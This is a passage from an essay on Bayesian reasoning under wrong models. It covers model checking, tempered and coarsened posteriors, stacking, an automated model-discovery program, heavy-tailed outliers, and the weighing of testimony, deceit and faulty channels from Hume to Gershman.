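Gelman and Shalizi think that model checking does, and should, lie outside Bayesian updating. They describe a "Bayesian agent", now usually software, that has a fixed set of hypotheses, is certain that one of them is exactly true, and learns only by Bayes' rule. The statistician using the agent doesn't believe that any of them is exactly true. They argue that every model used in social science is false, so an honest prior for the whole set would be zero. Someone has to check the agent's work from outside, because the agent gives zero probability to any data that would lead it away from the truth.

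In their own research on American voters, for example, they began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. When they plotted the survey answers next to the fitted curves, the model plainly didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary between states and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that a model was true.

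In a study of redrawn electoral districts, the usual model assumed that redistricting shifted election results by a constant amount. A graph showed that this assumption was wrong, and the revised model indicated that redistricting had mostly reduced the advantage of whichever party was ahead, rather than helping one party.

The statistician Mark Schervish writes, in a textbook that Gelman and Shalizi quote, that significance tests without a rival hypothesis "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He says that anyone willing to consider other models should add them to the set and recalculate the posterior. Gelman and Shalizi call this "deeply unhelpful advice", since nobody can list all the models that might be right.

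But a defender of Schervish could say that the checks compared the model with unstated rivals. People count switches because they suspect that one toss affects the next, and they plot voters by state because they suspect that states differ. The p-value would then be a rough substitute for a Bayes factor that nobody has calculated. This argument has some merit, because the odds against the village hall deal couldn't discredit the shuffle by themselves, and Gelman and Shalizi concede that p-values can greatly exaggerate the evidence against a hypothesis.

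Statisticians can suspect that a model is wrong without having an alternative that assigns a likelihood to the data. Around 1900, physicists knew that Newtonian physics could not account for Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other findings, but they could not have calculated a Bayes factor in favor of relativity or quantum mechanics, which didn't exist yet. Today physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be entirely right, although they have no replacement. A failed check is best understood as a reason to search for a new model. It doesn't give the probability that the old one is false, and it doesn't require a likelihood for "something else".

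Statisticians still have to decide which failures to act on, because with enough data practically every model fails some check. Gelman and Shalizi repeat a saying among statisticians that the chi-squared statistic, a common measure of misfit, ultimately measures the size of the sample. They therefore care less about whether a model fails than about how it fails and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they want to draw. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position "falsificationist Bayesianism" and reports that Gelman regards it as underdeveloped.

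### Learning more slowly

Statisticians distinguish three situations a reasoner may be in. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) takes the names for them from a textbook by Bernardo and Smith. A problem is *M-closed* if the true process is one of the candidate models, though nobody knows which. It is *M-open* if the analysts know that the true process is not among the candidates but can't write it down, perhaps because they lack the knowledge or the time. The *M-complete* case lies between these. The analysts have a fuller model that they believe, but work with simpler candidates that are easier to calculate or explain.

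Ordinary Bayesian updating suits the M-closed case. In the other two, Yao and colleagues, like Gelman and Shalizi, would prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For example, political scientists have debated whether people vote for the party closest to their own views or for the one that leans most strongly in their direction. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which voters do both. The reasoner with the fair coin could likewise consider every chance of heads from 0 to 1 instead of only 0.4 and 0.6. But a larger model takes effort to devise and may be too hard to compute, so statisticians have also looked for ways to use wrong models more safely.

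The simplest is to give the data less weight, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Statisticians call this *tempering*, and they call the result a *power posterior*. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Every Bayes factor is also raised to the power η, so n observations count as about η × n. In the example with 5,050 heads, the odds in favor of 0.6 are 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 under Bayes' rule, but only 1.5 to 1 with η = 0.01.

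Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, argued for tempering by presenting an experiment in which the ordinary posterior fails badly. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they picked x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. If it landed tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). The best prediction of y is therefore zero for every x. The candidate models were polynomials up to degree 50, the simplest being a flat line. The models were wrong only in assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half the points have none.

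These extra points made the result much worse, even though they lie exactly on the line that the reasoner should learn and ought to make the problem easier. With 100 data points, the ordinary posterior produced a wavy curve that predicted badly. In the main version of the experiment, which used unrelated predictors instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data increased. It did so even though the flat line had a substantial prior and was the nearest candidate in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A careless reader of Berk's theorem would have expected the posterior to concentrate on the flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), ordinary updating worked very well.

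They explain that Bayes' rule favors the wavy curves because an average over many of them can predict with little spread in one place and more in another, which no single candidate can do. That average therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does. This works well if the goal is only good probabilities for the next observation, but it gives a poor single estimate of y.

Their method for choosing η, *SafeBayes*, is designed to remove that reward. For each of several values of η, the program goes through the data in order. Before each new observation, it calculates the power posterior from the earlier ones. It then calculates the new observation's surprisal under each candidate and averages these surprisals, weighted by the posterior. It adds up the averages and keeps the η with the lowest total. The usual score averages the predictions first and then takes the surprisal,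 which lets a mixture of bad candidates score well. In the experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted almost as well as possible.

SafeBayes performed almost as well as ordinary updating when the model was right, and far better when it was wrong. Cross-validation and two standard criteria for choosing models also had serious trouble in this experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same problem. The method wouldn't help the reasoner with the fair coin, because the candidates 0.4 and 0.6 both have an average surprisal of 1.03 bits per toss. On average, the total is therefore the same for every η, which gives SafeBayes no basis for choosing a small one.

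### Allowing for a known amount of error

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power for the likelihood from an assumption about how wrong the model is. They suppose that one of the candidate models generated clean data, which small errors then turned into the observed data. Bayes' rule would normally condition on the clean data being identical to the observed data, which is false. Miller and Dunson condition only on the two being within some distance R. Since nobody knows R exactly, they give it a probability distribution with a mean of 1/α.

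They call the result a *coarsened posterior*. When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the two data sets, it is approximately a power posterior with:

η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

For small samples, the power is close to 1 and the method is nearly the same as Bayes' rule. For large samples, the power is close to α/n, so the data never count for more than α observations.

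In their example, the question is whether a chance is exactly 0.5. The rival hypothesis is that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each hypothesis has a prior of one half. The chance really is 0.5, but errors in the experiment raise the observed frequency to 0.51. Miller and Dunson allow for errors of about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If exactly 51% of the results are heads, their formulas give these posteriors for 0.5:

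| Results | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% |

With enough data, a tiny error makes the ordinary posterior reject the correct answer. The coarsened posterior doesn't, but it can still detect larger departures. If 56% of the results are heads, the probability it assigns to that answer falls to about 0.3%.

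Under Miller and Dunson's method, the reasoner's uncertainty eventually stops falling, no matter how many more results come in. They consider this appropriate, because a reasoner who suspects errors in the data should remain somewhat uncertain. But if the data turn out to be cleaner than expected, the reasoner has thrown away information.

The method also gives simpler answers when the candidate models differ in complexity. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two overlapping groups with slightly lopsided distributions, and fitted a model that assumes symmetrical, bell-shaped groups. As the data increased, the coarsened posterior stayed at two groups, while the ordinary posterior favored more and more, because the model can fit a lopsided group closely only by combining several symmetrical ones.

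Coarsening depends on knowing roughly how wrong the model is. The reasoner with the candidates 0.4 and 0.6 would need to allow for an error of 0.1, which gives α = 50. The 10,000 tosses then count as about 50, and 5,050 heads give 0.6 a reasonable probability of 55%. With α = 1,250, the same reasoner would still be 99% sure of 0.6. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) write in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that finding a suitable α can mean repeating a slow calculation dozens of times. In their experiments coarsening was often robust, but it has no formal guarantee of correctness and failed in some simple situations.

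### Does the choice of power matter?

Tempering now looks less effective than its early results suggested. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that with moderate or large samples the power has practically no effect on predictions, as long as it stays within a fixed range above zero. Suppose a reasoner tosses the two-headed coin but considers only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as possible chances of heads. A power of one half doubles the number of tosses needed to reach any given certainty that the chance is 0.6, but the reasoner still reaches it, and the predictions are then just as wrong as without tempering.

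So tempering doesn't repair badly calibrated predictions when the nearest candidate is also badly calibrated. Tempering can help with small samples, where a reasoner who trusts the data fully may make extreme predictions. After three tails in three tosses, for example, someone who adopts the observed frequency predicts tails forever. The theorem also assumes that the posterior gathers around the nearest candidate, which didn't happen in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, and it doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, because these never settle on one candidate.

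In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared five methods for choosing the likelihood's power from the data. They simulated an outcome that depended on three variables and fitted a model that left out the most important one. As the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000, the power from SafeBayes approached a constant. Bayesian cross-validation, which finds the power with which the model best predicts each observation from the others, gave powers that shrank towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/n.

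Two careful analysts with the same data and the same wrong model could report very different amounts of uncertainty, depending on how they chose the power. If the power shrinks like 1/n, then 5,000 observations count for about as much as 100 did, so the posterior stops getting narrower, much like a coarsened one. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior reliably approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting value only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The posterior mean becomes interchangeable with the best-fitting value only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

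Statisticians can also use predictive checks to choose the power on the likelihood. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) lowers the power only as far as the measured misfit warrants. In its example, a model infers the different senses of a word from the words near it. A power of 0.6 gave the best results, while at 0.3 the senses collapsed. This approach seems sensible because it discards information only to the extent that there is evidence of a problem with the model.

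### Averaging predictions instead of choosing a model

Tempering slows the reasoner's progress towards a single candidate. *Stacking* gives up the idea that one of the candidates has to win. In the version of Yao and colleagues, each candidate k receives a weight w_k. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and the analyst chooses them to maximize:

(1/n) × sum over i of log [sum over k of w_k × P(yᵢ | all the other data, candidate k)]

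Each candidate model predicts each observation from all the other observations, and the analyst looks for the blend of these predictions that gives the observations the highest probability. Leaving out the observation being predicted prevents a complex model from being favored just because it fits the data it was trained on.

For the fair coin, with weight w on 0.6 and 1 − w on 0.4, the blend gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the best value for that probability is 0.505, so w = 52.5%. Bayes' rule was practically certain of 0.6, but stacking gives the two candidates nearly equal weights, and its probability of heads on the next toss is very close to the true 0.5.

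Stacking has another advantage over averaging the candidates by their posteriors, which can depend heavily on details of a model that barely affect its predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior with a spread of 10 leads to nearly the same estimate as one with a spread of 1,000, since both are practically flat over that range. But the wider prior spreads its probability over a range a hundred times larger, so the model becomes about a hundred times less probable.

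The weights are no longer probabilities that the candidates are true, so a scientist can't use them to learn which theory is right. They are also fitted to one kind of prediction and may not suit others. The blend for the fair coin is nearly right about one toss, but using equal weights to predict a pair of tosses would give two heads a probability of 26% instead of 25%. More generally, Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average can't reproduce every kind of process. For example, if an outcome is the sum of two random quantities, averaging a model of each won't give the distribution of the sum.

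Stacking also doesn't help when all the candidates err in the same direction. If a coin is two-headed and the candidates put the probability of heads at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the best blend is 0.6 alone, and only adding a new candidate can correct the error.

### Adding models when the errors are too large

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that searches for new models automatically. It keeps a pool of models, weights them using an approximation to Bayes' rule, and chooses the next experiment where their predictions differ most. When even the best model fits badly, the program prompts a large language model to propose new ones, giving it the data and, in some tasks, the current models' errors. The program then fits the new models to all the data and recalculates the weights.

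The program reserves no probability for a catch-all. A new model enters with a prior of the same form as the others, and the weights always add up to one over the current pool. It is therefore close to just-in-time Bayesianism, with a definite rule for when to search. The rule uses the *relative error* of each observation, which is:

|observed value − predicted value| / |observed value|

The program computes the best model's relative errors, with a small minimum on the divisor so that values near zero don't inflate them. If the median error exceeds a threshold, the program requests new models. This is a predictive check with a fixed summary statistic.

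Murphy tested the program on simulated chemical reactions, among other things. For each of 57 reactions, it had to discover how the speed depends on seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to twelve laws that the language model had proposed. After 25 measurements, it had found an accurate law in 78.4% of its runs. An earlier system, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas, did so in 15.8%.

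In a second comparison, Murphy ran the program with only the nine textbook laws and no language model to propose others. After 15 measurements, the full version's success rate was 33 percentage points higher. Both versions always succeeded on the nine reactions that followed a textbook law, so the entire advantage came from the 48 reactions whose law was missing from the list. But the comparison doesn't separate the language model's initial proposals from those it made later in response to large errors, so it is unclear how much the trigger itself contributed. In one run that Murphy describes in detail, the errors triggered searches after the sixth and fifteenth measurements, and the second search found a law that sharply reduced the error.

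The program shares some weaknesses with human reasoners who think of hypotheses late. The language model can have access to the data before it proposes a range for a new law's constants. As Murphy notes, a narrow range around values that already fit will inflate the law's weight by counting the same evidence twice. To save computing time, the program also reduces the pool to six models when one has more than 90% of the weight and its median error is at most 5%, which can discard a law that would have been useful later. The program chooses experiments on which its models disagree, so it is unlikely to measure where they all make the same wrong prediction.

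The trigger can also miss an important failure. Suppose 14 of 15 measurements agree with the best law to within 1%, but the fifteenth, the only one at a high temperature, is ten times larger than predicted. The median error is still at most 1%, so the program doesn't search for new laws. At least eight of the 15 measurements would have to fit badly before the median rose. In the chemistry tests the program also used errors from the previous round of fitting, so a measurement that raised the median could still take effect one round late. Murphy acknowledges that the median can delay the search after "a single informative failure". Using the median keeps one faulty measurement from misleading the program, but it also prevents a search when one correct measurement contradicts every law in the pool.

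## Is a strange observation news about the world, or a fault or deceit in the report?

A single measurement that contradicts known laws may be a discovery or a mistake. Reasoners usually observe the world through a *channel*, such as an instrument, a witness or a written message. Since instruments can fail and witnesses can lie, a Bayesian needs a model of the channel as well as a model of the world. When a report is very strange, the details of the two models determine which one the reasoner doubts.

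### A reading of 20

Suppose a reasoner thinks some quantity is probably close to 0 and gives it a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An instrument whose error is also normal, with a standard deviation of 1, gives a reading of 20. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 10.

If the prior was right, the quantity is near 0, and if the instrument was working, it is near 20, so neither supports a value near 10. Yet the reasoner is now more than 99% sure that the quantity lies between 8 and 12. The posterior is exactly as narrow as it would have been after a reading of 0, even though the model had assigned a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁵ to a reading of 20 or more.

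The reasoner attributes half of the deviation to the quantity and half to error because the normal distribution has thin tails, which make large deviations extremely improbable. A quantity of 10 combined with an error of 10 is already very improbable, but a single deviation of 20 is about 10⁴³ times less probable.

The result changes if either curve has heavier tails. The blog post *Bayesian surprise* (2017) uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with about 3% of its probability more than 20 units from the centre, compared with about 1 part in 10⁸⁸ for the normal curve. The table shows the most probable value of the quantity after various readings.

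| Reading | Both normal | Cauchy error, normal prior | Normal error, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 | 19.90 |

Suppose the prior is centered on 0 and the instrument reads 20. If only the error has heavy tails, the instrument sometimes goes badly wrong, so the more extreme a reading is, the more completely the reasoner ignores it. If only the prior has heavy tails, the quantity is sometimes far from 0, so the reasoner follows the reading. If both are Cauchy distributions, the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 20, and the reasoner can't choose between them.

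Andrade and O'Hagan write in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* that Bruno de Finetti noticed this behavior in 1961 and Lindley described it in 1968. In 1973 Dawid established conditions under which a reasoner will reject an outlier that is far enough from everything else. Statisticians now call the subject "resolution of conflict". *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) explains that such proofs are hard because the predictive probability is an integral that changes as the outlier moves away.

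The same mathematics can protect either the prior or the data. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) puts the heavy tails on the prior because the analysts trust their data. They also want this prior to give much the same results as an ordinary one when it doesn't conflict with the data. This similarity is convenient, but it means that ordinary readings do little to show whether the analyst chose the right tails. All three models in the table give the same estimate for a reading of 2, and their estimates for a reading of 20 differ because of the tails the analyst chose before seeing any data.

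That decision is easier to discuss if the model includes faults. Suppose the instrument works 99.9% of the time, with normally distributed errors, and otherwise gives a random reading between −100 and 100. After a reading of 3, the odds are about 6,000 to 1 that it is working. The odds are even at a reading of about 6.6, and at 20 they are about 5 × 10³⁸ to 1 that it is broken, so the reasoner keeps the original prior for the quantity. Someone can use the instrument's repair record to dispute the 99.9% figure, but the shape of a tail is harder to dispute with such evidence.

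### Hume, Price and the lottery

Philosophers in the 18th century argued about the same choice when judging the testimony of witnesses. David Hume proposed in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. The Welsh minister Richard Price, who had published Bayes's work on probability, replied that people rightly believe very improbable things on weak testimony every day. If a newspaper is right two times in three, readers who see a particular lottery result reported there should give odds of 2 to 1 that the report is correct, even though the odds against that result were enormous.

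In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman uses Bayes' rule to work out when Price is right. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten announces that ticket 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. If another ticket won, the witness had a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, but could then have named any of 999 wrong numbers, so the probability of a false "79" is about 1 in 10,000. This small probability offsets the low prior, and ticket 79 has a 90% chance of being the winner, however many tickets there are.

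Now suppose an urn contains one white ball and 999 black ones, and the same witness says that the ball drawn was white. The prior is again 1 in 1,000. But a witness who misperceives a black ball can only say "white", so the probability of a "white" report when the ball is black is 1 in 10. Given the report, the probability that the ball was white is only 1 in 112.

The urn example refutes Price's claim that improbability alone doesn't weaken testimony when nobody intends to deceive. The lottery gives the same answer as the urn if the witness has bet on 79 and so always says "79" when speaking falsely, because the probability of a false "79" then rises to 1 in 10. Earman concludes that a report of a miracle may resemble either case, depending on the details.

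Earman dismisses Hume's maxim as nearly a tautology, because it means only that we should believe a miracle when the testimony makes it more probable than not. He thinks Hume's account of learning from experience is a worse fault, because it treats a regularity with no observed exceptions as certain. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost "reasoned justly". Earman replies that the prince had surely seen molten metal harden as it cooled, and so should have given solid water a small positive probability, which Cromwell's rule would require even without that experience.

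Not everyone accepts this verdict on Hume. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls it an "abusive and merciless attack". Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, reports that there is still no consensus on what Hume meant. On one reading, the rarity of miracles is strong evidence against them, but better evidence could outweigh it. On the other, our uniform experience of the laws of nature is decisive. Only the second reading conflicts with Cromwell's rule, and Earman's calculation is useful whichever reading is right.

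### Reports that change how far we trust their source

The witness in these examples has a fixed error rate. In practice, people also judge witnesses by what they say, and someone who tells us that the Earth is flat loses credibility. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in 2003. A source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its report has nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the prior probability of the claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim. After the report, the probability that the source is reliable is:

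r × h / [r × h + (1 − r) × a]

Trust in the source falls if h is smaller than a, and rises if h is larger. Suppose that r is 90%, that the claim's prior probability h is 1%, and that an unreliable source tosses a coin to decide whether to assert the claim, so a is 50%. Hearing the claim then lowers trust in the source from 90% to 15%, but raises the probability of the claim from 1% to 16%.

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere proposed a model with more kinds of source. Reliability ranges from 0, for a source that always says the opposite of the truth, to 1, for one that always tells the truth. If a reasoner considers all these values equally likely and the source makes a claim with a prior of 1%, the source's expected reliability falls from 50% to about 34%. When the source then makes a claim on an unrelated subject, the reasoner roughly halves the odds that the new claim is true. Treating a claim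 as evidence against itself can be sensible, for example with a dishonest used-car dealer, but it is also dangerous. In simulations by Olsson and colleagues, groups of artificial agents that reasoned this way tended to split into opposing camps.

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people, without being prompted, use a speaker's identity to judge a claim and use the claim to judge the speaker. Participants read, for instance, that a specialist nurse or a drug addict had said one of the best remedies for a severe cough was Valium, or was plenty to drink. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch likewise found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in how people revise their trust in a source.

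McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, objects that the model's reliable witness is infallible and its unreliable witness is random, while nearly all real witnesses are imperfect but make statements that still depend on the truth. In McGrew's model, a witness has a 75% chance of correctly naming the winning ticket in a 100-ticket lottery, and all wrong answers are equally likely. If the witness says that ticket 1 won, the probability that it did rises from 1% to 75%. The probability that the witness is correct stays at 75%, because an incorrect witness was no more likely than a correct one to say "1".

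A second, equally reliable witness then says that ticket 2 won. The earlier testimony makes this claim improbable, so making it does lower the witness's credibility. On McGrew's assumptions, the probability that the second witness is right falls from 75% to 43%, while the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 0.25% to 43%. If a third independent witness also names ticket 2, both figures rise to 99.6%. McGrew describes the agreement as "giving back" the credibility that a single witness lost.

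### When agreement helps and when it is too good to be true

Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, argued against Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can establish any event that isn't impossible. Earman's version of the result assumes that every witness says either that the event happened or that it didn't. If each has a probability p of affirming it when it happened, and q when it didn't, then N witnesses who all affirm it multiply its odds by (p/q)^N. The witnesses needn't be right most of the time. If they affirm the event 90% of the time when it happened and 60% of the time when it didn't, 35 witnesses who all affirm it make an event with a prior probability of one in a million more probable than not.

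Agreement between witnesses can raise the probability of an improbable claim more than that of an ordinary one. The chapter *Testimony* (2003), in Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose each of two independent witnesses has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one picks a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects and both witnesses name the same one, the probability that this person is guilty is 90%. With 100 equally likely suspects, it is 99%, although the prior was only 1%, because two random guesses would rarely agree.

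All of this depends on the witnesses being independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens if there is a small chance that something has gone wrong for all of them at once. Its simplest example is a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

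After five positive tests in a row, the probability that the pot is British is 95%. It falls to 62% after 20 and 51% after 30. A long run of positives would be unusual even for an ordinary British pot, so it is evidence that the pot came from one of the exceptional workshops. The test can't show where those workshops' pots were made.

Gunn and colleagues then turn to police identity parades. In an experiment they cite, witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and when the culprit was absent, 80% of them picked somebody. With six people in the line, each witness therefore has about a 13% chance of choosing an innocent suspect. Gunn and colleagues also assume a 1% chance that the parade is biased, for example because the suspect looks different from the others, so that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand,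 the probability of guilt peaks at 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are still less convincing than three.

Under ancient Jewish law, if all 23 judges of a court voted to convict someone of a capital crime, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues model this using error rates from a study of juries and a 1% chance that the proceedings are biased, in which case each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. The probability of guilt is then 59% after a unanimous vote, 79% with one dissenting vote, and 95% with two. As they acknowledge, real judges talk to each other, so the exact figures mean little.

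After a common failure, agreement between reports remains informative unless the failure removes all connection between the reports and the truth. If the test still worked slightly on the exceptional pots, the probability of British origin would fall at first and then rise towards 100% as the results accumulated. The reasoner would in effect discover that the test was poor and learn to use it.

### One report and three explanations

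Suppose a message reports an event with a prior probability of 1 in a million, and the message was certain to arrive if the event happened. There is a 1 in 100 chance of a random fault in the channel, but such a fault would produce this particular message only one time in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sender is a deceiver, who would choose this story one time in 100.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the message | Prior × likelihood |
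|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Random fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 |
| Deceit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

Deceit is ten times as probable as the event. A random fault had the highest prior of the three explanations but is now the least probable, because a fault could produce any of countless messages, while a deceiver chooses which one to send. In the lottery example, an honest mistake could name any wrong ticket, but a witness with a bet on ticket 79 has a reason to name that one. A fault may well explain a strange reading on a single dial, but it rarely explains a strange message that is coherent and detailed.

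The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 100 for the likelihood of the message under deceit. If the message says that the reader has won a prize, as swindlers often claim, that likelihood might be one half, and deceit would be 500 times as probable as a real prize. If nobody would gain from inventing the event, the likelihood might be 1 in 100,000, and the event would be 100 times as probable as deceit. The same issue arises when someone writes a prompt to steer a text predictor, because the writer chose the words for their effect.

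Now a second source reports the same event. If the sources are independent, both reports can be deceitful only if two deceivers chose the same story by coincidence. The probability of that is 0.00001 squared, or 1 in 10 billion, while the event still has its prior of 1 in a million. The odds are now nearly 10,000 to 1 in favor of the event. But if the same deceiver controls both sources, the second report was bound to agree with the first, so it adds no evidence and the odds still favor deceit by 10 to 1.

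Usually the reasoner doesn't know which of these is the case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a deceiver who controls the first source also controls the second. The probability of a false story from both is then about 1 in 10 million, and the odds favor a real event by only 10 to 1. If the same deceiver might control every source, adding more can't raise the odds above 10 to 1. To raise them further, the reasoner needs a source that this deceiver is unlikely to control.

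This may explain a contrast that Hume drew without much argument. He would believe in eight days of total darkness in January 1600 if authors in all languages and travellers from all countries agreed that it had happened. But if Queen Elizabeth's physicians, the whole court and Parliament said that she had died and come back to life a month later, he would blame "the knavery and folly of men". A defender of Hume could point out that a single conspiracy might include a whole court, but hardly writers in every country. Hume himself gave a different reason, that such knavery is always more believable than a violation of the laws of nature.

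### A deceiver who could have done anything

Hume's answer about the queen shows how a deceit hypothesis can become immune to evidence, since a deceiver could have arranged any report. But the hypothesis can't give every possible report a high probability, because the probabilities of all the different reports have to add up to one.

Suppose the reasoner has heard one report, so the odds favor deceit by 10 to 1, and the same source then sends ten more reports, each adding a detail about the event. Each detail had a probability of 1/2 if the event happened and 1/10 if a deceiver was inventing details freely, so each new report multiplies the odds in favor of the event by five. The event is more likely than deceit after two of these reports, and the odds in its favor are nearly a million to 1 after all ten.

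Someone determined to believe in deceit will say that each new detail is just what a deceiver would have said. In effect, they assign the detail a probability of 1 under deceit after seeing it. The odds in favor of deceit then double with each detail and reach about 10,000 to 1 after ten, so details that should have convinced the reasoner of the event make deceit look almost certain. As with the stuck instrument, the mistake is to combine the prior of a vague hypothesis with the likelihood of a precise one.

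A well-informed deceiver is harder to rule out. If the deceiver knows what the truth would look like and imitates it perfectly, each detail is as probable under deceit as under the event, and no further report from that source can distinguish the two. But perfect imitation takes more knowledge and skill than ordinary deceit, so it should have a lower prior. If only one deceiver in 1,000 could do it, perfect imitation starts 100 times less probable than the event. As further details arrive, ordinary deceit becomes negligible, and the odds approach about 100 to 1 in favour of the event. Only evidence from another source can raise them further.

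### Blaming the channel

Philosophers of science know this problem as the *Duhem–Quine thesis*, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Every experiment that tests a theory also tests *auxiliary hypotheses*, such as the assumption that the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole group is false. Scientists can therefore save any theory by giving up an auxiliary hypothesis. Jon Dorling and Michael Strevens, among others, used Bayes' rule to decide which hypotheses to blame.

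Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, applies their analysis to everyday beliefs. Let H be the main hypothesis and A the auxiliary one, and suppose that the observation E is impossible if both are true. Strevens also assumes that E is certain if either is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(H | E) = P(H) × [1 − P(A | H)] / [1 − P(A | H) × P(H)]

Suppose a physicist is 99.9% sure of a theory and, independently, 99% sure that an instrument works. A reading that contradicts the theory lowers the probability of the theory to 91% and the probability that the instrument works to 9%. If the physicist had been only 90% sure of the theory, its probability would have fallen to 8%, and the instrument would probably be working. The reading casts more doubt on whichever assumption was less certain beforehand. Gershman emphasises that a strong belief can therefore survive contrary evidence without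 wishful thinking.

But the calculation assumes that a broken instrument was certain to give this reading. Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think, because they tend to expect few explanations, each of which makes the evidence nearly certain. Broken instruments are usually less predictable. Suppose that this one, if broken, was equally likely to show any of 1,000 readings, while the rival theory predicted the actual one. The physicist who was 99.9% sure of the original theory should now be only about 1% sure of it. Someone who blames a faulty report without accounting for how many other readings the fault could have produced can keep almost any theory.

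In Gershman's account, "ad hoc" is only a label for hypotheses with a low prior and a high likelihood, and good and bad ones differ only in these numbers. When irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams blamed an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then blamed the odd motion of Mercury on another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained the motion without it. Proposing Vulcan was not unreasonable, since the same idea had worked for Uranus. Both proposals also gave astronomers a place to look.

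The best way to decide whether to blame the channel is often to test it where the answer is already known. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen that, if real, would have shown that atoms were emitting particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. James Chadwick found that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. That result lowered trust in the assistants for a reason that had nothing to do with whether anyone liked their conclusion. In another case, physicists traced an apparent observation of faster-than-light neutrinos to faulty equipment.

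When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon in 1610, it was also reasonable to doubt the telescope. The instrument was new, people had no firm grounds for trusting its optics, and most other telescopes were too poor to show the same details. Continuing to doubt it after good telescopes became available would have been a way to avoid the evidence.

Gershman contrasts such specific doubts with attempts to discredit an entire "measurement device", such as the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking. Someone who distrusts the whole device doesn't need to explain any particular result. But that distrust should also apply to results the person likes and to everything they have already learned from the same channel, including whatever made the new report seem improbable. For example, a reader who has believed a newspaper for years, and then rejects one of its reports because it doesn't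 fit the earlier ones, can't consistently conclude that the newspaper always lies.

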